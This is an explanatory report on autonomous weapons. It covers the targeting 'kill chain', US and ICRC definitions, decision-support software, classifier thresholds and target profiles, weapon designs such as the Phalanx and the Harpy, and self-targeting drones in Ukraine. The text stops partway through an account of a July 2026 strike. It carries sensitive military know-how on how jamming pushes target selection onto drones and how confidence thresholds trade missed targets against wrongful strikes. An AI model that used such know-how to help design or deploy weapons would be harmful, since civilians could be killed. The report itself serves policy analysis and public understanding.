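# Human and machine decisions in modern warfare, and where the AI sits in autonomous weapons

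## What has to happen before a weapon strikes, and what makes a weapon autonomous?

A military strike is an attack with a weapon on a particular object, place or person. In a modern armed force, it follows a long series of decisions, some that people made days earlier and others that software made in a fraction of a second. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons existed before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that learns from data to recognise objects, rank options or draft plans. Armed forces now use AI in many places other than the weapon itself. To work out where AI sits in a strike, readers need to know the order of events and the terms that defence ministries and lawyers use to describe them.

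### The kill chain

US forces divide a strike into six steps, nicknamed the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence goes back to an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the ground. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* also applies the six steps to operations that kill nobody, such as an airdrop.

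Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher has been shelling a town from somewhere in a wooded valley, and the army defending the town wants to destroy it.

To *find* it, intelligence staff use earlier attacks to work out which roads the truck probably uses, then send a surveillance drone over those roads. Software compares each shape in the drone's video with military vehicles it has learned to recognise and gives it a score. One shape scores above the confidence threshold, the level at which the software treats an object as a match, so the software draws a box round it on an analyst's screen. The analyst agrees that it looks like a launcher and nominates it, which at this stage means only that it deserves a closer look. In the *fix* step, staff establish whether the object is the launcher and exactly where it is. A second drone takes a thermal picture, the analyst sees launch tubes that are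 still warm, and software calculates coordinates from the two camera angles. The U.S. Air Force also expects someone to estimate at this point how long the target will stay exposed, since that determines how fast everyone else has to work.

Then the truck moves. In the *track* step, software keeps the camera centred on the truck while a drone operator watches, ready to take over if trees hide it and to raise the alarm if it parks beside a farmhouse. Meanwhile, the *target* step goes on at headquarters, where staff officers choose an effector (the thing that will deliver the force). They pick a guided missile from a battery twenty kilometres away, which planning software has ranked first. They check that the strike fits the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and against whom troops may use force) and that no friendly aircraft will cross the missile's path.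 They also estimate how many civilians the strike might hurt. A military lawyer advises, and a commander approves the strike.

That approval is the human authorisation, and people often call it "pulling the trigger". They also use the phrase for two events in the *engage* step. The first is the battery crew's release command, which launches the missile. The missile flies to the coordinates and steers itself onto the truck. The second event comes on impact, when the fuze in the missile's nose detonates the warhead. The fuze is the physical firing mechanism, and in this example it is a simple switch. Finally, to *assess* the result, the operator flies the drone back over the road, and the analyst compares the pictures and recommends either leaving the wreck alone or striking again.

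In real operations, Air Force planners carry out the steps at the same time when they have only minutes, and they go back a step when new information invalidates the old.

### Strikes planned in advance and strikes on short notice

The time people have for all this varies enormously. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the last edition of US joint targeting doctrine open to the public, separates deliberate from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance. They may schedule an attack for a set time, or prepare one and keep it on call. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a building that staff watch for days and that becomes a target only when a certain person or piece of equipment arrives. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or become worth attacking, during an operation.

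In the air war, the difference is roughly days versus minutes. Aircrews fly from an air tasking order, a document that matches aircraft to targets for one 24-hour period. Staff need 72 to 96 hours to prepare each order, so a headquarters usually has about five in progress, from one whose results analysts are still assessing to one for which strategists are just setting objectives. A target that appears after the order has gone out goes through the dynamic process, which a team may have to complete in minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour in both cases but acknowledge that staff may describe a dynamic target in less detail before the attack.

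If the army knew about the rocket launcher and had a missile battery waiting for it to appear, it was an on-call target, planned deliberately but attacked dynamically. If nobody expected it, doctrine calls it an unanticipated target. Either way, the commander might declare it a time-sensitive target, meaning one dangerous or valuable enough to justify diverting drones and weapons from other work. Mobile ballistic missiles are the standard example, because staff know they exist but not where they are. The label is a little misleading. Air Force doctrine objects that commanders also apply it to important targets that are unlikely to move soon, such as an enemy headquarters.

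The timetable also affects what the person who fires decides. On a planned mission, the joint force commander approves the targets, and the air commander then passes engagement authority, the power to attack, to the crew. The pilot can still hold fire, but other people chose the target and calculated the aim point, perhaps three days earlier, and the pilot can redo little of their work from the cockpit.

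### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The definition is in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the first version. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) finds the core of the definition unchanged in the revision, except that "operator" replaces "human". Officials use the definition to determine which weapons need an extra review by senior leaders before development and again before troops receive them. The directive bans no weapon, as Kahn (2023) points out in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*.

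The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions and the law of war that rests on them, uses nearly the same words, but to persuade governments to agree a treaty. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and describes how they work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings fit a target profile, the set of characteristics that it treats as a target. The user therefore does not know which particular object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the adviser Neil Davison explains that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike. In the terms of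 the invented case, the human authorisation came earlier, and a passing truck now triggers the release command or the physical firing mechanism.

Both definitions depend on the same two verbs, select and engage, and neither mentions a level of intelligence. The ICRC says explicitly that these weapons may use AI but need not. It counts landmines, for which the "profile" is a weight on a pressure plate. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, along with cyber weapons and unguided munitions, so the two bodies do not cover quite the same weapons. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, have selected and engaged targets on their own for decades. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably autonomous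 under the Pentagon's wording. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports that governments discussing these weapons at the United Nations have mostly kept AI out of the definition too.

AI changes what a weapon can recognise and the kinds of place where it can do so. A trained image recogniser can sometimes tell a tank from a tractor, which a pressure plate cannot do. The Pentagon treats the use of AI as a separate question from autonomy. Its 2023 text sets additional testing and ethical requirements for weapons that contain AI, and Kahn counts the clear line between AI and autonomy among that text's main improvements.

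A weapon can also use AI without being autonomous. The ICRC would not call a missile autonomous just because it uses a great deal of AI to navigate without satellites or to stay locked on a truck that someone has already picked out.

### Semi-autonomous weapons

The Pentagon calls that last missile a semi-autonomous weapon system, meaning one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected targets, choose when to fire and steer itself through the final approach, as long as the operator selects the targets. Even a homing missile that locks on after launch can count, if the crew follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets they chose.

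Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends largely on what it means to select a target. The term "specific target group" had no definition until 2023, and Scharre regards the new definition as the most significant clarification in the directive. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If the crew fire a missile at the rocket launcher that the analyst has been watching, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If they send the same missile to circle over the valley and attack any launcher of that type, it is autonomous, because they have selected only a type and an area and left the choice of vehicle to the weapon.

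Some cases fall in between. Just Security describes a hypothetical in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt them down one by one, as members of a group that no longer exists. The question is timely because in 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

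The wording of the definitions creates a second difficulty. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that someone *intends* to use only on targets an operator has selected. Many weapons fit both descriptions. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under supervision, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. In the Pentagon's internal review, officials must treat a weapon as autonomous if it has any autonomous mode. But an outsider trying to classify a particular strike would have to know which mode the crew had selected.

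### Decision-support systems

Much of the software in the launcher example is decision support rather than part of a weapon, so it belongs to neither category of weapon. A decision-support system analyses data or recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. Blanchard and Bruun sort its outputs into three kinds: descriptions of what is there, predictions such as where enemy troops will move, and recommendations such as a target or a course of action. The box that software drew around the truck was a description, and the planning software's ranking of the missile batteries was a recommendation.

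Armed forces have long used decision-support systems, many of them built on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Newer ones use machine learning and large language models, and can combine far more sources than a room of analysts could read. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons in one phase of the targeting cycle, mission execution, whereas decision-support systems can help to draw up target lists beforehand, follow targets during the mission and assess the damage afterwards. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a tractor for a launcher attacks the tractor, but if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person has to accept the identification before an attack goes ahead.

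The ICRC therefore excludes decision-support systems from its definition of autonomous weapons and discusses them as a separate concern in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. Under that definition, an army could use AI to nominate every target in a campaign and have crews fire ordinary guided missiles at all of them without ever using an autonomous weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

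Journalists and officials more often use simpler terms, which describe a person's position relative to a "loop" of machine action. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon does not attack a target until a person approves. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can step in.

Writers apply the labels differently. Just Security equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, a subset of autonomous weapons that people can override before the damage becomes unacceptable. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) instead equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous. It also classes the Phalanx gun as out of the loop, although a crew supervises it, on the ground that no human can monitor and react at the machine's speed. In AFP's *Robots tueurs*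 (2026), Laurent Gisel of the ICRC similarly describes the crews of shipboard missile defences as supervising the system without approving each shot. The point about human speed is fair, but it leaves the same gun with two labels, depending on whether the test is that a person may intervene or that a person realistically could.

The labels are also limited in a more basic way, because they describe only what a person can do around the engage step. In the strike on the launcher, an analyst, a commander and a missile crew were all in the loop, but none of them saw the shapes that the recognition software scored too low to show. If the real launcher was among those shapes, their three approvals could not have corrected the omission. A weapon that circles over the valley has nobody in the loop, yet people chose the valley, the hours and the target profile. The ICRC insists that the decision to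 attack remains theirs, and that commanders must judge, when they activate the weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful. Blanchard and Bruun note that the types of target may be fixed even earlier, while engineers are designing the system.

The difference matters when reading official statements. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine but did not publish it. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. When asked about it, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not say whether those include deciding which vehicles reach an analyst's screen.

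## What does each part of an autonomous weapon compute?

In the strike on the rocket launcher, software drew a box round a truck, and an analyst, a commander and a missile crew did the rest. An autonomous weapon must do every step itself: find an object, identify it, follow it, reach it, and fire a gun or set off a warhead. These steps require quite different calculations, and engineers solved several of them decades before anyone could train a computer to recognise a tank.

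*Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reduces the process to three stages: sensors collect data, a computer processes the data, and the weapon applies force if the result fits the target profile. The draft text before the UN's expert group in June 2026 described a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components". As Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the autonomous functions may therefore be in the weapon itself, in a separate radar or computer, or in both.

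In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that "AI" covers military systems with very different weaknesses, and that critics should name the particular system they mean. If AI means software that learns from data, the only AI in a weapon is its trained models, whose settings come from examples. The rest of the software follows fixed rules that programmers wrote, however elaborate. The line between AI and other software is still a little blurred. A digital thermostat has two rules, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Kayser and Pletsch, asks whether it would become AI with 17 rules, or with 20.

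### From sensor to warhead

*Sensing* turns something physical, such as heat, light, sound or a radio wave, into numbers. A passive sensor only receives, while an active one, such as a radar, sends out a signal and measures what comes back. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) note in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that active sensors on missiles are more accurate but often have a shorter range, and that enemies can detect them more easily. The output is raw data, such as a grid of pixel values or a list of echoes with their directions and delays. Sensing relies mostly on physics and signal processing and doesn't need a trained model. The choice of sensor limits what the rest of the weapon can compute. For example, a weapon that measures only radio emissions has no data about the building underneath a transmitting antenna.

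*Detection* turns those measurements into a list of places where something might be. Kayser and Pletsch describe software that either looks for anomalies, such as bright spots, sharp edges or odd textures, or compares the pixels with stored pictures of the target. An anomaly detector can run on fixed rules and need not identify what it finds. The ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, carried a sensor that could separate water from everything else. It could detect something floating in the sea but could not distinguish a boat from a crate. Many newer detectors are trained models that draw a box around an object and name it in one pass, so detection merges with the next step.

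*Classification* gives the patch of image or signal a label and usually a score. Automatic target recognition, the military name for detection and classification by software, has existed since the 1970s. In the versions that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed, engineers chose the features to compare: shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, sound for a submarine. The software checked these features against a stored library. The makers of Norway's Naval Strike Missile say operators turn photographs of ships into three-dimensional heat models, which the missile compares with its infrared camera's view to identify the class of ship.

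A trained model learns its own features from thousands of labelled pictures, combining simple elements such as corners and contours into whole objects. It copes much better with variety than a hand-written list of features does, but the engineers may not know which features it relies on. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on snow, the model may have learned partly to recognise snow. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, says in Kayser and Pletsch's report that training data must closely resemble the conditions of use. This is difficult for weapons because battlefields are chaotic, enemies disguise their vehicles, and armed forces often keep the relevant pictures secret.

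*Tracking* takes a series of detections and estimates where the object is, how fast it is moving and where it will be next. The computer usually does this with formulas that predict the next position and correct the prediction when a new measurement arrives. A trained model can help in video, for instance by recognising the same truck when it comes out from behind a barn. If there are several tracks, the computer also has to rank them, and simple rules can handle much of this too. Guns that defend ships generally engage the most imminent threat first. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and may suggest letting it fall if nothing of value is there.

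*Navigation* gets the weapon to the right area. It computes a position and a course from satellite signals, motion sensors and sometimes a camera. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most military machines with "autonomous" navigation followed a list of coordinates that a person had entered. That may be enough in the air and at sea, where there are few obstacles, but it fails when the enemy jams the satellite signal. One solution is to use a camera to match the ground below to a stored map, and a trained model can help with the matching.

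*Guidance* steers the weapon over the last stretch, onto the object it is tracking. The computer uses the target's direction and the weapon's own motion to work out commands for the fins or propellers. Guidance is among the oldest kinds of autonomy and predates the term "artificial intelligence", which researchers coined in 1956. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces mass-produced American examples to the Fido torpedo, first used in combat in May 1943. Its underwater microphones picked up the noise of a German submarine, and the torpedo homed in on it.

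*Release and detonation* come last. The release command fires the gun, launches the missile or starts the drone's dive, and a fuze then sets off any warhead. The input is often just a yes or no from the earlier steps, or the impact of the weapon's nose. Some weapons compute more, such as the Naval Strike Missile, which can choose the point on the ship to hit and adjust the fuze to suit. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, have the least time to react. According to an estimate that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, a system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that needs half a millisecond can stop a shot from ten metres. These reaction times are too short for a crew member to approve the shot, and they leave the computer little time for elaborate analysis.

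### Scores, thresholds and target profiles

For each candidate object, a trained classifier typically produces a set of scores, such as 0.83 for "rocket launcher", 0.12 for "lorry" and 0.05 for "tractor". The computer compares the highest score with the confidence threshold. In this example, the object counts as a rocket launcher if the threshold is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9. A decision-support system marks a match with a box on somebody's screen. In an autonomous weapon, Sari explains, the match replaces validation and approval, and the attack follows.

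The score of 0.83 measures how strongly the model favours the label "launcher" over the others. It can be read as an 83 per cent chance that the object is a launcher only if engineers have compared the model's scores with real outcomes, in conditions like those of the mission, and corrected them.

A hypothetical test range holds 1,000 vehicles, ten of them launchers. With the threshold at 0.6, the software flags nine launchers and 40 other vehicles. At 0.9, it flags seven launchers and five other vehicles. Raising the threshold therefore means the software misses two more launchers but wrongly flags 35 fewer vehicles. The share of flagged vehicles that are launchers rises from 18 per cent (9 of 49) to 58 per cent (7 of 12).

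Suppose the software, with its threshold still at 0.9, is used in a busy valley with one launcher and 1,980 other vehicles. If its error rates stay the same, it will wrongly flag about ten vehicles and have a 70 per cent chance of flagging the launcher. On average, about one match in fifteen will be correct. A munition that dived on its first match would very probably hit the wrong vehicle, even though the model and threshold were unchanged. A test result from one place can therefore be a poor guide to another, even if fog, camouflage or unfamiliar lorries don't alter the error rates.

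Somebody has to choose the threshold, which means deciding how many missed launchers are acceptable to avoid wrongly striking one lorry. That is a military and moral judgement, even though it may be recorded as a single line in a settings file. Public descriptions of weapons seldom give the threshold or identify who chose it. It could be the engineers during development, the officials who approve the test results, or the crew before a mission. Kayser and Pletsch report that some existing weapons require the user to enter specific limits for each mission, while others offer a few ready-made modes. They see an advantage in requiring specific limits, because it forces users to think about what those limits should be.

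Besides the threshold, the target profile includes a broad category of target, which people also choose. Sari describes a general working assumption that autonomous weapons search for members of a category an operator has specified, rather than defining their own sets of targets. According to Work, American designs similarly compare objects with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything outside it.

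With a trained model, however, people no longer write the whole profile. They supply the label and the pictures, and training produces the characteristics that the software matches. A commander may therefore know that the profile is "tank" without knowing what else would match it, whereas an older profile at least had a list of characteristics the commander could read.

Raising the threshold does not prevent every error. A classifier can correctly identify a tank when the crew has already surrendered or a family is sheltering beside it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that recognition software could not assess either circumstance. The one exception they knew of was the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, since retired, that could detect raised arms. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 would not protect the family, because the profile contains no condition about bystanders.

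### Four designs compared

The four weapons below all have a computer somewhere between the sensor and the shot. In the last column, AI means a trained model.

| Design | What it measures | What counts as a match | Who or what picks the individual target | Who or what gives the release command | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship gun, automatic mode | Radar echoes | An object that is approaching, on course to hit the ship and within set speed limits | The gun's computer | The computer, while a crew supervises | Nowhere; fixed rules throughout |
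| Radar-homing missile | Radio emissions | A signal like that of the radar the crew intends to hit | The aircrew, before launch | The pilot, at launch | None needed; signal matching and guidance formulas |
| Loitering munition with an image classifier | Camera or thermal images | A score above the threshold for a chosen type of target | The munition's computer, within an area that people set | The munition's computer, which starts the dive | Classification, and often detection and tracking |
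| Computer-timed rifle sight | Camera image and distance | No target profile needed; the shooter judges | The shooter | The sight's computer, after the shooter squeezes the trigger | Possibly in following the target; the timing is ballistics |

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, and it has defended US Navy ships since 1980. According to Sari, once an engagement begins, it searches for targets, detects them, evaluates the threat, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without input from an operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that the computer evaluates a threat by checking whether the object is getting closer, whether it would hit the ship on its predicted path, and how fast it is moving. It engages only objects within a set range of speeds, and the crew can adjust the limits by hand.

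Those rules work because very few things fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. They don't identify the object. On the published description, a friendly aircraft that approached on the wrong course at the wrong speed would pass all three tests, and few guns of this kind have equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by radio. Safety therefore depends partly on where and when the crew switch the gun to automatic. The land-based version engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship's gun can also fire at fast attack boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

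Britain has disputed that guns like the Phalanx select their targets. According to Sari, it told the UN group in 2018 that such guns detect targets using parameters a controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select a target by their own reasoning. If selection requires reasoning, a munition that compares a score with a threshold probably doesn't select its targets either, and very few weapons would meet the British test.

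Radar-homing (anti-radiation) missiles attack air-defence radars by flying towards their transmissions. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomy, describes the sequence in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires. After a certain distance the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, and nobody supervises it on the way. Horowitz adds that the radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital. The missile would still home in on it, because the radar's signal carries no information about who is in the building.

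When a pilot chooses a radar and fires an anti-radiation missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous because its seeker only refines the point of impact. Sari's classic example is the American HARM (High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile). The Israeli Harpy drone selects the radar itself. It flies to an area its operators have chosen, compares the signals it detects with a library of hostile radars, and attacks one that matches. Boulanin and Verbruggen observe that in this mode the Harpy family operates very much like an anti-radiation missile. The Harpy's signal matching may be no more sophisticated than the missile's, but a newer Harpy can circle for nine hours, so far more can change on the ground between the human decision and the explosion.

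Matching a target is much harder with a camera than with a radio receiver, and this is the step that uses AI. In Horowitz's example, engineers train an image classifier on a particular kind of target, such as Russian tanks, and load it onto a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target). The munition checks one image after another until something matches. Horowitz calls the algorithm "deterministic". That description fits a trained model if engineers freeze it after training, as they can, because it then applies the same settings to every image and does not go on learning in flight. It is still hard to predict what the model will do with an image unlike any in its training set.

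The rifle sight reverses this arrangement. The best-known example comes from the Israeli company Smart Shooter. A soldier aims at a target, locks the sight onto it and squeezes the trigger. The sight follows the target in its camera image, calculates where a bullet would go, and lets the rifle fire only when the two line up. The soldier authorises the shot by squeezing the trigger, the computer gives the release command, and the rifle's ordinary firing mechanism carries it out. Work lists the timing of fire among the functions that the US armed forces have automated as computers improved, and the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows this automation.

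A soldier with such a sight still chooses the target, and the computer only adjusts the timing of the shot by a fraction of a second. If the soldier aims at a farmer with a spade, the computer will help to hit the farmer. But rifle electronics are starting to inform the choice of target too. Elbit, another Israeli company, sells a rifle computer called ARCAS, with a processor in the forward grip and an eyepiece on the helmet. Elbit claims that ARCAS can measure distance, correct the aim, find the source of enemy fire and distinguish friend from foe. An error in distinguishing friend from foe would be more serious than a slightly mistimed shot, because it could lead the soldier to shoot the wrong person.

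### The computer on the drone and the computers in the data centre

In early 2023 Ukrainian forces captured a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, and found an Nvidia Jetson TX2 inside. This small commercial computer can process data from several sensors at once with very little delay. The AI scientist Alexander Nedergaard told Kayser and Pletsch that it was just what a drone would need to recognise objects in images, but that it would suit AI-based navigation equally well. An autonomous weapon of this kind would need such a processor, but finding one does not prove that the drone was autonomous, because only the software would show what the processor was used for.

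The standard TX2 has eight gigabytes of memory and draws at most about 15 watts. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes and can draw 700 watts, and data centres link thousands of such chips. Whether a model fits on a chip depends largely on how many parameters it has, which are the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes per parameter, an image recogniser with 50 million parameters takes up a tenth of a gigabyte and fits easily on the drone. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two H100s. Engineers can shrink language models to run on small computers, but the smaller versions are generally less capable.

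The two kinds of computer therefore tend to do different work. A drone's processor performs a narrow analysis of the image in front of it, many times a second, while a data centre can search and combine collections of data too large for a drone to carry. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention the reported American use of machine learning to search the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers, and note that analysis on that scale happens away from the weapon because it needs so much computing power. For the foreseeable future, Sari expects autonomous weapons to take on only the later tasks in choosing targets, such as matching an object to a profile. To run the whole process by itself, a weapon would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to the wider intelligence picture, and the ability to judge whether a source is reliable.

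On-board computers keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. Horowitz concludes from this that effective autonomous weapons generally will not have a data link, so a model that runs only in the cloud (on a provider's remote computers) almost by definition cannot power one. This holds for a drone beyond radio range, but it is less convincing for a weapon with a dependable connection, such as a gun wired to a nearby command post. A remote computer could select that gun's targets without human approval, and the UN draft's wording might make that computer a component of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) goes further and would treat the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, regardless of what fires the shot.

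### How many weapons can do this?

The most detailed public count is almost a decade old. By April 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen, then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, had catalogued 381 military systems, 175 of them armed. They found some autonomy in targeting in 154 of the 381. Of these, 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and 50 only helped an operator decide. Another 31 helped an operator and might also have been able to attack by themselves, but this could not be confirmed from public sources. The remaining 24 were surveillance machines, almost all unarmed.

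Most of the 49 models defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming fire. Among loitering weapons, Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only four models in service that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves, all of them Israeli. The 49 is not a world total, because they counted models rather than individual weapons, concentrated on the largest arms-producing countries, and left out guided munitions such as the Naval Strike Missile, which would have needed a separate study to catalogue.

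Their findings on AI are now the most out of date. In 2017 machine learning in weapons was used only in experiments, and they thought it unlikely to reach deployed systems soon unless engineers could make its behaviour easier to verify. By 2023 Kayser and Pletsch were describing the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone that reportedly runs machine-learning algorithms on board.

Newer figures are hard to compare with the old ones. Horowitz says about 40 armed forces have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, whereas Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defences alone in at least 89 countries. They probably differ in what they count as autonomous. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports growth in the number and variety of producers, but it works from examples. According to the campaign's *Research and monitoring*, its research team also monitors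 weapons that exist or that manufacturers have announced, but it selects those with features relevant to the debate on autonomy and does not try to count them all. No later survey as broad as Boulanin and Verbruggen's from 2017 appears to have replaced it, so there is no good public estimate of how many weapons now carry a trained image recogniser.

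## What changes when a drone picks its own target after launch?

A human pilot chooses the target for most attack drones in Ukraine. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and uses a control stick to steer the drone into the target. This requires a radio link that carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. CSIS identifies that link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, and much of the recent work on autonomous drones began as an attempt to do without it.

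### Why jamming moves computation onto the drone

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone receives on. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 500 metres from the drone reaches it 400 times more strongly than the pilot's equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. The pilot's radio link is most likely to fail as the drone nears whatever the defenders are protecting. Hills or the curve of the Earth can also block the signal. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, both armies jam the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets.

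Autonomy is only one way to counter jamming. Russia turned early to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, and in 2025 it began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Ukraine put more of its effort into on-board AI. A drone with no control link gives the enemy no signal to jam or trace to the operator, and operators have become prime targets. On-board autonomy might also save labour, since a single hit by a small piloted drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS.

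Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* describes a Ukrainian attack near the occupied village of Borysivka on a building that seemed to shelter a Russian drone team. Russian jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones sent against it. For the third attempt, a Ukrainian pilot called Lipa used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa selected the target and pressed a button, and software took over the flying. The crew lost contact during the approach, but the drone kept correcting its course, and a second drone filmed it hitting the target and exploding. Nobody established whether the strike hit any soldiers.

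Jamming explains that design well, because Lipa had picked the target before the link failed. It doesn't explain as well why an army would let a drone choose its own target, because an army that knows where a fuel depot is can program the coordinates. Software has to choose only if the link will fail before anyone can see the target, or if nobody knows exactly where the target will be.

### Target lock, bounded search and free search

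News reports use "AI drone" for three abilities that leave very different decisions to people. These abilities can be called target lock, bounded search and free search.

With *target lock*, a person picks a particular object and the drone tracks it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a field test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose Lupynis drone is used by dozens of military units. The pilot chose a car that an employee was driving, waited for the drone to lock on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. The on-board computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which would take about 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. Its neural network learned from combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but the pilot decided which car to attack, so in the Pentagon's terms this is a semi-autonomous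 weapon. If jamming cuts the link after the lock, however, the pilot can't call the drone off, even if a child runs into the road.

In *bounded search*, people choose an area and a type of target, and the software chooses the object. The missile that circled over the valley in the invented case worked this way. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, makes software that lets a drone find a stationary target such as an oil tank and hit it without a pilot. The people who launch such a drone have to judge every object of that type in the area in advance, including those they don't know about, which is much easier for a fenced depot than for a city street.

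In *free search*, a drone attacks whatever its software recognises, without anyone choosing a particular object or a narrow type of target beforehand. Its battery and launch point still limit where it can go. The closest reported case is a 2024 Ukrainian trial, described in HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, which draws on a *New Scientist* article. A unit fighting near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The drones sent back no video. Alexander Kokhanovsky, the manufacturer who supplied the technology, said anything in that area would die.

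Kokhanovsky's description cannot be literally right, because a model attacks only what it has learned to recognise. But it suggests that the drones' training limited what they could attack, rather than an order about a particular enemy. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and Kokhanovsky said the targets had included a couple of soldiers and a truck. Nobody recorded the attacks, and the unit inferred that its drones had killed the soldiers. Kokhanovsky did not oversee the trial in person. The public evidence for the earliest reported killings by self-targeting drones in this war is therefore a supplier's second-hand account of a one-off test.

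All three abilities can run on the same airframe, camera and computer, as Hindustan Times notes, so a photograph of a wrecked drone rarely shows which ones it had.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 3 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of its Molniya drone on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) quotes him as adding that a drone detector no longer saves anyone. Detectors that rely on picking up a drone's radio signals cannot detect one that isn't transmitting.

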